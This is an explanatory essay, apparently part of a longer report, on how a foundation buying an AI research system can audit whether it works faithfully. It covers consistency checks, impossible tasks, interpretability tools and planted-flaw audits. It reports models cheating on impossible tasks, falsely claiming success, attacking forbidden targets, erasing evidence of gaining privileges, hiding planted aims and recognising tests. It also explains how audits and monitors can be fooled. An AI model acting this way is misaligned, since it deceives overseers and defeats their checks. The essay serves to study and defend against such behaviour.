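A fresh set of tasks removes this error, but it doesn't help if the versions differ in how well they fool the specialists. Suppose all 20 versions are right on 80 per cent of reports, but half of them get a quarter of their bad reports past the specialists and the other half get 60 per cent past. The specialists will then pass 85 per cent of reports from the first group and 92 per cent from the second. The supplier will usually choose one of the more deceptive versions, and a fresh audit by the same specialists will confirm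 the 92 per cent. Only a better check would show that the chosen version is still right on just 80 per cent of reports, like all the others.

Ngo expected this kind of selection to stay weak, because finding ways to fool expensive checks by trial and error would take years. A rough calculation supports him. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about what the specialists approve of, while 100,000 pass-or-fail marks in training could convey up to 100,000 bits. Christiano replied that a little information might be enough, because a model that has already learned a great deal about the world, including what specialists tend to like, may need very little data to acquire one motive rather than another. He also thought that developers could train a program to predict the expensive verdicts, and then use its predictions to train the system.

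That last suggestion describes something that could easily happen by accident. The supplier has 200 expert verdicts on file, and an engineer who wants a better AI judge uses them as examples. The new judge then scores the next round of training, so the audit has influenced the system's training even though nobody trained the system on it directly. The 200 verdicts also can't provide an unbiased correction for the new judge, because its scores will match them more often than they match new verdicts.

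None of the experiments above measured how quickly a specialist audit becomes less reliable under this sort of pressure. Ngo's position seems right for a supplier that audits two or three versions a year, but much less so for one that uses the audit at every stage of development. A buyer can ask how many versions the supplier audited and what it did with the results. If an audit reveals a fault, the supplier should fix it, even if that means training on the failures, but it then can't reuse that audit and needs a new one.

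A new audit may be hard to arrange even for a supplier that can afford it. *EuroExec* (2026), a test in which experts evaluate how AI systems handle executives' decisions, notes that a different group of experts would produce different numbers, and that the organisation gradually loses access to the original graders, which makes it harder to extend the results to newer models. The foundation could save some of last year's reports and have the new specialists grade them again without seeing the old verdicts. If their pass rate for the same reports is 6 points lower, they are stricter, and the foundation shouldn't attribute a drop of that size in this year's pass rate to this year's system.

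### Rare failures and shared errors

If the system makes a disastrous mistake in one report out of 5,000, 300 random audits will miss it 94 per cent of the time. The auditor can improve her chances by looking where she expects trouble. Suppose a quick screen flags 500 of the 10,000 reports as suspicious, and she spends 150 of her 200 audits on those and 50 on the rest. She will find more failures, and she can still estimate the overall rate if she weights each group by its size. But if the 50 audits of unflagged reports are clean, she can only put an upper limit of 6 per cent on the failure rate in that group, so about 570 of its 9,500 reports could still be bad.

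Failures concentrated in the most important cases would be worse. A system might be careful with ordinary reports and cut corners only when a government was about to spend billions on its advice, and a random sample would contain few such cases or none. If there are enough of these cases to check, the auditor can include all of them. But a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to release a particular AI system, has no similar cases to sample.

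More audits don't help with errors that all the auditors share, such as the physicists' belief in the aether. Asking two specialists to grade the same report shows how much their verdicts vary, as METR's regraded solutions did for maintainers, but it won't reveal a false assumption they both accept. Recruiting auditors from rival schools of thought can uncover some of these assumptions. Planted errors are less useful here, because people can only plant errors they recognise.

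### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting for the outcome can expose an error that all the specialists share, as testing on finished research can. The foundation would keep each dated report, record what it implies about the programme's effects, and compare this with the results when they arrive. This takes longer than testing on finished research, but the results can't leak beforehand because they don't exist yet.

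However, what the foundation does with a report can determine whether it ever sees the outcome. If it funds only the programmes that the system supports, it will learn which of those fail, but not which of the others would have worked. A system that calls the evidence unsound whenever there is the slightest doubt would build up an excellent record while blocking many good programmes. To measure that error, the foundation has to fund a few of the rejected programmes, chosen at random. This wastes some money in the case of reading programmes, but the same method would be unacceptable for dangerous AI systems.

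Early outcomes are also proxies for later ones. Reading scores after one year come soon enough to be useful, but the foundation may care whether the pupils still read at fifteen or have better lives at forty. For a seven-year-old who starts the programme today, checking a claim about life at forty would take 33 years. A programme can raise first-year scores by drilling pupils on the test, and if developers keep whichever version of a system best predicts those scores, the system will come to favour such programmes. A check after one year would still catch many reports that merely impressed a reader on the day, which counts in Ngo's favour.

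## Tests that need no correct answer

An audit works only if its specialists can find out whether a report is right. For some questions nobody can, at least not in time to be useful. A tester can still learn something about the system, because some pairs of answers can't both be right, and some claims of success can't be true whatever the sixty papers contain.

### Answers that have to fit together

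Suppose the foundation asks its system how likely it is that the main conclusion of the sixty papers is sound, and the system answers 70 per cent. In a separate conversation, the foundation asks how likely it is that the conclusion is *not* sound, and the system answers 50 per cent. The two figures should add up to 100 but add up to 120, so the foundation knows that at least one answer is wrong without having read any of the papers.

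The two answers can also be used to calculate a minimum error. If the evidence supports a probability of *p*, the first answer, 70 per cent, is off by |0.7 − *p*|. The second, 50 per cent for the opposite outcome, is off by |0.5 − (1 − *p*)|, or |*p* − 0.5|. Whatever *p* is, these errors add up to at least 0.2, so the answers are off by at least 10 points on average. Answers of 70 and 30 would be consistent, and the smallest possible error would be zero, but the actual error could still be large. If the evidence supports only 20 per cent, both of those answers are off by 50 points.

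*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is an early paper that describes the method in general terms. The tester finds questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, such as adding up to one, and then searches for cases where the model's answers violate it. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

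For example, the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't tell whether a rating of 0.3 is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent, but after the move it put the chance at zero.

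Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models to forecast events that had not yet happened. They measured each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2, so the foundation's 70 and 50 would not quite count as strong. The table gives the percentage of strong inconsistencies.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to one | 52.6 | 10.9 |
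| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Some quantities, such as sports records, can move in only one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Forecasts of two related events should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The last check compares two ways of calculating the probability that both *A* and *B* happen. Multiplying the probability of *B* by that of *A* given *B* should give the same result as multiplying the probability of *A* by that of *B* given *A*. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong inconsistencies. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler checks and only slightly better on the most complicated one.

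A third experiment is closer to the foundation's problem, because it concerned judgements people disagree about. The experimenters asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that this is wrong without knowing which suspects deserved bail.

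The foundation could similarly show its system the same study twice, once under a famous professor's name and once under a student's, and ask whether the analysis supports the conclusion. If the verdict changes with the name, one of the two verdicts is wrong. The foundation should not ask whether the result is likely to hold up, because the author's record is relevant evidence for that question and a faithful system could reasonably give different answers.

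More recent tests have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes tests that make a controlled change to the model's input, such as adding a hint. They mainly check whether a second model can detect the change's influence. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the change shifted Astra's answers. Unlike a pair of probabilities adding up to 120 per cent, such a shift doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, because a patient's opinion can be real evidence about the patient.

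Forecasts that influence their own outcome are another exception. If the foundation will expand the reading programme only after a favourable report, the probability that the programme reaches a thousand schools depends on the system's report. Two copies of the system could then give different answers, and each would be right if the foundation acted on it.

Serious inconsistencies may be rare in a capable system, so it helps to search for them. On the chess positions, a search that kept modifying boards to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect with a model that predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. The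 foundation should therefore reword the passage that the system's conclusion depends on.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

An experiment can also avoid needing the right answer by setting a task that has none. For instance, a programmer could ask for a function that must return both 3 and 4 for the same input. If the model reports that the function works, nobody has to grade the code to know that the report is false.

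Both figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from tests of this kind, but Anthropic's 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 counts attempts to cheat, while the 29 per cent for GPT-5.5 counts false claims of success. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran the GPT-5.5 test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports lower rates for two earlier models, 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. A model could cheat and admit it, or falsely claim success without trying to cheat, so the two figures don't show which company's model is more honest.

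Anthropic also ran its test with an added instruction not to cheat. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model tried to cheat, using figures from two summaries of Anthropic's documentation, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking*.

| Model | By default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
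| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0 | 12.5 |

The tasks remained impossible with the instruction, but it cut Opus 4.7's cheating by almost three quarters, so an inability to refrain from cheating doesn't explain the model's default rate. Such an instruction can also increase cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, it cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

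All eight figures in the table are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if each came from 40 runs. If so, a rate of 45 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between the default rates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance. The drop for Opus 4.7 is about three and a half standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance.

OpenAI reports large improvements in its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. In one simple test, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the final answer fails to mention the missing tool. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a further test in which the model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task. The tester authorises one target and plants a second,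 forbidden one from which the model could steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 48.2 per cent of cases and Astra in none. This second test measures whether a model stays within its instructions when it can't otherwise succeed, which is related to honest reporting but not the same.

The foundation can make its own task impossible by asking the system to redo the analyses in all sixty papers after making the data file for one of them unreadable. If the system reports sixty completed analyses, even a staff member with no training in statistics knows that the report is false. She first has to check that the task is impossible, because if the missing data is also posted online, the system may have found it there and done nothing wrong. She should also include some runs in which every file works, because otherwise a system that always reports trouble with a file would get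 a perfect score.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction methods score judges when nobody has the right answers. They reward a judge for agreeing with another judge more often than expected by chance. In a simple version, two judges independently call each paper "sound" or "unsound". Their score is the probability that their verdicts match on the same paper, minus the probability that one judge's verdict on one paper matches the other's verdict on a different paper.

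Suppose 60 per cent of the papers are sound, and each judge reads carefully and is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two judges agree on a paper if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each judge says "sound" 56 per cent of the time, so the probability that their verdicts on two different papers match is 0.56² + 0.44², or about 0.51. The payoff is the difference, 0.17. The table compares this with other ways of reaching a verdict.

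| How the judges decide | Match on the same paper | Match on different papers | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| One reads carefully, the other always says "sound" | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Both always say "sound" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both are always right | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Both say "sound" if the abstract is confident, as half are | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

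Subtracting chance agreement works well against lazy judges, who earn nothing by always giving the popular answer. But the last row shows a serious problem, because two judges who read only the abstracts and share a taste for confident prose earn more than two judges who are never wrong. In this version, careful reading is a judge's best strategy if the other judge reads carefully too, but the pair can do better by relying on the same shortcut, even without conspiring. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their work is likely to be more correlated than that of human researchers. Two AI judges could therefore easily have learnt the same shortcut.

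*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The experimenters wanted to see whether the method also works on models that weren't trained to earn its payoff. The participants were Meta's Llama 3.1 models in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the only expert was a Mistral model with 7 billion. Across 85 subject domains, larger participants received higher scores on average, and scores were positively correlated with accuracy at the domain level. This is somewhat surprising, because in theory a payoff should affect only a model trained to earn it.

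To show that the scores meant anything, the researchers had to compare them with accuracy, which takes an answer key. They had no key for the quality of the reasoning, so they assumed that larger models in the same family reason better. That assumption is plausible, but the result comes from questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that the scores would track the truth on a question where all the models share a mistake.

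A simpler approach is to let models rank one another. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model answers each question and then ranks all the answers, including its own, after the names are removed and the order is randomised. Unlike peer prediction, this method doesn't reward judges for agreeing beyond chance. If most of the models prefer a firm conclusion, the firmest report will rank first. Removing the names may also fail to hide authorship, because models can recognise it from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Under stronger assumptions, researchers can also estimate each judge's accuracy from the agreement between several judges.

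### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

One inconsistent pair of answers shows that at least one of a system's answers is wrong, but no number of consistent pairs can prove that all of them are correct. Suppose a system that is wrong about a question still gives consistent answers 90 per cent of the time, while a system that is right always does. Each consistent pair then favours the system being right by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, and ten independent pairs favour it by only about 2.9 to 1. If the system makes the same mistake every time, the ratio stays at 1.

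The foundation's main worry is a mistake of this sort. A system that has overlooked the shared data set may give a 90 per cent probability that the conclusion is sound and a 10 per cent probability that it isn't, and repeat those answers after any rewording and under any author's name. An apparent-success seeker also has good reason to be consistent, since a reader who notices a contradiction will think less of the report. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may hold for an elaborate false story, but the checks help much less with an omission, because a system that leaves out the shared data set has no invented details to keep consistent.

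An inconsistency proves that the system made an error, but a faithful system can make errors. A false claim to have finished an impossible task is stronger evidence of unfaithful pursuit, provided that the system had noticed the obstacle. Even then, the supplier can say that its system rarely makes such claims, and testing that takes many runs.

A system that is honest about impossible tasks may not be honest about tasks that are possible but hard to check. It could have learnt to report obstacles outside its control, such as an unreadable data file, but to hide its own choices, such as skipping forty appendices because they were tedious. Such a system would pass every test that uses a broken file. To test for this, the foundation could leave all the files readable, record which ones the system opens, and compare the record with what the system claims to have read. This test doesn't require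 the right answer about the reading programme either. It would catch a claim to have read an appendix that the system never opened, but it would miss the same claim if the system had opened the appendix and ignored it.

A capable system may also recognise that a task is impossible on purpose. In the test with the forbidden target, OpenAI found that much of Astra's reasoning about how it would be graded concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time available for testing.

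In a similar test, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so these results may overstate what it would do in reality. Even so, a buyer who knew only about the test in which Astra never attacked the forbidden target would probably not have expected these attacks.

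All of these tests become proxies once developers train on them. Fluri and colleagues imitated such training by telling GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and then answer both together. Strong inconsistencies between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. But inconsistencies between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and performance on Bayes' rule did not change significantly. The model had improved on the check for opposites without becoming much more consistent in general. A supplier could get a perfect score on that check without any training by having a program answer each opposite question with 100 minus the system's first answer.

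Training on broken files could teach a system to mention only error messages, and training on peer-prediction payoffs could teach several systems the same shortcut. Developers have also had time to choose between models by their results on these tests. Anthropic (2025) already reported results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in its Claude 4 documentation.

The foundation should therefore keep whole types of check out of training, since new examples of a familiar type may only measure how well the system learnt that type. If the supplier trained on questions and their opposites, the foundation can test the system with Bayes' rule or swapped author names. The foundation also has to know what the supplier trained on. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain which of the alignment tests it had built after training and how the test with the forbidden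 target related to training. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

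## Looking for evidence inside the model

The tests so far examine what a system writes or does, so they can't separate two systems that do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose two systems both trace the shared data set and report it, one because it is trying to find out what the evidence supports and the other because it suspects that specialists will check. The calculations behind their reports differ, and the circularity argument covers only behaviour, so if the foundation could examine those calculations, it might learn which system it had bought without knowing anything about reading programmes.

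A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in each of several dozen layers before it produces the next word. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Whoever runs the model can record them, or change them and see how the output changes. A customer who uses the model over the internet usually can't do either, so the foundation would need the supplier's cooperation.

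*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model would answer "Austin" whether it first worked out that the state is Texas or had learnt to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The researchers found activity associated with Texas before the answer appeared. When they replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had worked out the state first. But this kind of analysis takes a lot of human effort for every prompt.

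### Three ways to read activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one that detects dishonesty, a researcher collects passages that the model wrote honestly and others that it wrote dishonestly, and records the activations *h* at one layer for each. She then chooses a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

probability of dishonesty = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

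is close to 1 for the dishonest passages and close to 0 for the honest ones. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. After that, checking a new passage costs almost nothing. However, the weights will pick up any difference between the two sets of passages. If all the dishonest ones come from stories about criminals, the researcher may have built a detector of crime fiction.

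A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled passages. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to do so with only a few of its units active at a time. It learns a large collection of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates each list of activations as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where almost all the strengths *f* are zero. Researchers call the directions features. To find out what a feature stands for, someone looks at the passages where it is strongest and names what they have in common. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The usual test of a name is how well it predicts when the feature will be active, and a name can pass that test by describing something that merely tends to accompany the real cause. A feature labelled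 "shared data" might respond only to the word "cohort". Nobody would notice until the system met papers that shared data without using that word.

The newest tools put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of a model for this. One copy receives activations and writes a short description of them. The other reads only the description and tries to recalculate the activations. The two train together, and the first gets a higher reward the closer the second comes. The researchers measure success as

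fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activations),

and their versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and then penalised the first copy for drifting away from that style.

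The researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

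In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could inspect the data directly, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

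### Reading a model's suspicions

Anthropic has used these descriptions in its audits before release, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarises two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found that the model appeared to reason about a grader when neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain computer privileges it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, the removal was an attempt to avoid detection. If the descriptions are accurate, they are the sort of evidence the foundation wants, because an apparent-success seeker would leave its thoughts about how the work will look out of its report.

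It is hard to know whether these descriptions are accurate. In the audit of Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this, since nobody can observe the model's beliefs. Instead they checked that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the work, reports them in under 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Šekrst and Geld object that a model that only detected artificial wording or the typical format of a test would produce the same pattern without believing it was being tested.

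Their broader objection is that a description can identify something without being true of it. A witness who mentions "the doctor in the red hat" may help the police find the right man even if he is a dentist. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But against fluent accounts with one, two or four false claims, it scored higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. A description that scores well therefore almost certainly belongs to the activation in question, but its score is very weak evidence for any single claim in it.

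Bazzani and Mossing looked for tasks where they could check the descriptions. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to look up a fact with a broken tool, a problem much like the foundation's unreadable data file. They kept the runs in which the model made up a result without disclosing it, and some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method, but the test shows what a useful description of fabrication would look like.

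They also tested whether the descriptions could show when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers checked this by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. The descriptions improved at this only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better versions of the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, varying who the system expects to read its work remains a more direct way for the foundation to find out whether the system would have done the same work unchecked.

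The researchers also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The improvement may not extend to claims about the system's reasons, which the foundation cares about most, because those are harder to check than claims about the text.

### Where the circularity returns

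Researchers can test whether a probe detects dishonesty only on cases where they know the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all from Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the cases they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and give three reasons why examples of it are hard to label.

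A misleading act may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead. One model learnt to summarise loan applications under rewards that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities.

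A model may also be playing a part. In one test, it plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The test would count this answer as dishonest. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been a sincere mistake.

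The foundation's problem is somewhat easier, because a mere habit of claiming to have read unopened appendices would be bad enough. The foundation can also use its record of which files the system opened to label claims about reading as true or false. It could train a probe to tell the two apart, then use the probe on claims that no record can settle, such as "the overlap doesn't affect the conclusion". But it couldn't confirm that the probe still works on those claims.

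Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this approach in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They trained detectors on cases where people could trust the measurements and tested them on cases where people couldn't. In their simplest data set, each example is a short program about a vault that holds a diamond. A robber and a protector take several actions, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its listed contents. The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code forces the vault to report full shine and a diamond inside. All three measurements would then be positive even though the diamond was gone.

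The measurements always matched the truth in the trusted examples but sometimes didn't in the others, and the detectors had no labels showing where they didn't. The score was the probability that a detector ranked a random case with a real diamond above a random case with only faked measurements, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task is hard because "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the trusted examples equally well. Ngo and Christiano were arguing about the same kind of ambiguity. One of the better methods trained a probe to recognise what was unusual about examples in which the measurements contradicted one another.

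Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs, although Roger and colleagues say in one place that none came close to a model trained on the true answers and in another that all four did. On stories about an AI with a profit target, probes helped but still did much worse than a model trained on the true answers. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they scored the fakes higher. On the most realistic of the four tasks, judging whether a program was correct, the simple methods did better than the probes. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers built the tampering into the examples, so these results are mainly of historical interest. But they show that a detector can do well on one kind of tampering and worse than chance on another.

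### Planting a flaw to look for

Researchers can also create a known case by training a particular flaw into a model, then ask people who don't know the flaw to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that predicts people's ratings and supplies the score in training. The aim is close to apparent-success seeking. They planted it in several phases, one of which used documents that more or less stated it, and also trained the model to conceal it. The aim led to dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Some of these were absent from the training and appeared only because the model had generalised from the aim.

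Four teams then audited the model without knowing its aim, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Access to the training data helps greatly in such an audit. An auditor who finds one of the planted documents immediately understands most of what is going on, according to Marks in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). When Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, searching the training data and using interpretability tools seemed to help the most. Agents given Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions could find the aim without access to the training data. That is encouraging for a foundation whose supplier keeps its data secret, but the model had still learnt from documents that stated its aim, and a flaw that developed by accident would not come from such documents.

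Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted flaws even closer to the foundation's worry. Each of their five models behaved badly only when told that its responses would reach the user without review. One left out clear risks, and another did only part of the task. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it. In these tests, the flawed models behaved badly no more often than matching models without the flaw.

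They then trained every model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the model's adjustable numbers. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch. When the training could change 5 per cent of the numbers, each flawed model came to show the behaviour faster than its counterpart. If the training can change too many numbers, both models learn the behaviour, and if it can change too few, neither does.

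The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. When trained to do this with only 5 per cent of its numbers free to change, it reached 64 per cent of the score that it reached with all of them free. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search had caught it doing. Part of this difference may be due to how hard its developers had trained it against those two behaviours. The auditor also has to suspect a flaw before she can write examples of it. And when Kane and colleagues compared the five planted models at 5 per cent, none learnt very well to leave tasks unfinished (as an AI does when it skips the appendices), not even the model with that flaw.

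### Detection rates on 56 models

A single planted model can show that a method can work, but not how often. Marks estimates that the chocolate-loving model took 8 to 12 person-months to build. AuditBench contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half the models learnt their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

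The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table gives the success rates for ordinary chat and some of the tools.

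| What the agent could use | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus varied fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus varied openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus answers given while the model's activations are pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

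The three best tools use no internal evidence. Tools that do use it raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Pushing models towards honesty did harm partly because it made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

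Internal evidence helped with some behaviours. On one of the easier models, the agent discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that had no internal access. In another case, the behaviour planted in the model was to write code to pass specific tests for impossible problems and present it as a complete solution, an almost pure case of apparent-success seeking. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the connection. A better investigator might have noticed it, so these results depend on the agent's skill as well as the tools.

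### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has some flaw, and that an audit detects the flaw 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If π is the initial probability, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

probability of the flaw after a clean result = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *a*)].

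Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the flaw, and 20 of those would pass the audit. Of the 800 without it, 760 would pass. A system that passes therefore has a 20/780 chance of having the flaw, or about 2.6 per cent.

Now suppose that the 90 per cent detection rate came from models with planted flaws, and that the audit detects only 40 per cent of flaws that arise naturally. Then 120 of the 200 flawed systems would pass, and the probability that a system is flawed after a clean result would be 120/880, or about 14 per cent. A foundation that relied on the 90 per cent rate would underestimate this risk by a factor of five. The probability of a flaw after an alarm depends much less on the detection rate. It would be 82 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second, and the foundation should investigate either way.

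The average success rate on the hardest AuditBench models was 22.2 per cent. If an audit detected natural flaws at that rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw only from 20 to 17 per cent. The real figure might be worse, because the benchmark can't measure the false-alarm rate. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it never gives a clean result. A supplier that wants to use such an agent also has to test it on models without the flaw.

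Nobody has an estimate of the detection rate for natural flaws. Marks proposes to estimate it from widely used models whose faults have since come to light, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming its tests and the flattery for which OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o. If an auditor tried her method on ten of these and detected four, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the probability of a flaw after a clean result would be about 11 to 16 per cent. That would be much better than having no estimate, but it would probably still be too optimistic, because ordinary users noticed these faults and the foundation is worried about the ones they don't notice. Using several methods would help only to the extent that they miss different flaws.

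### Should auditors compete on planted flaws?

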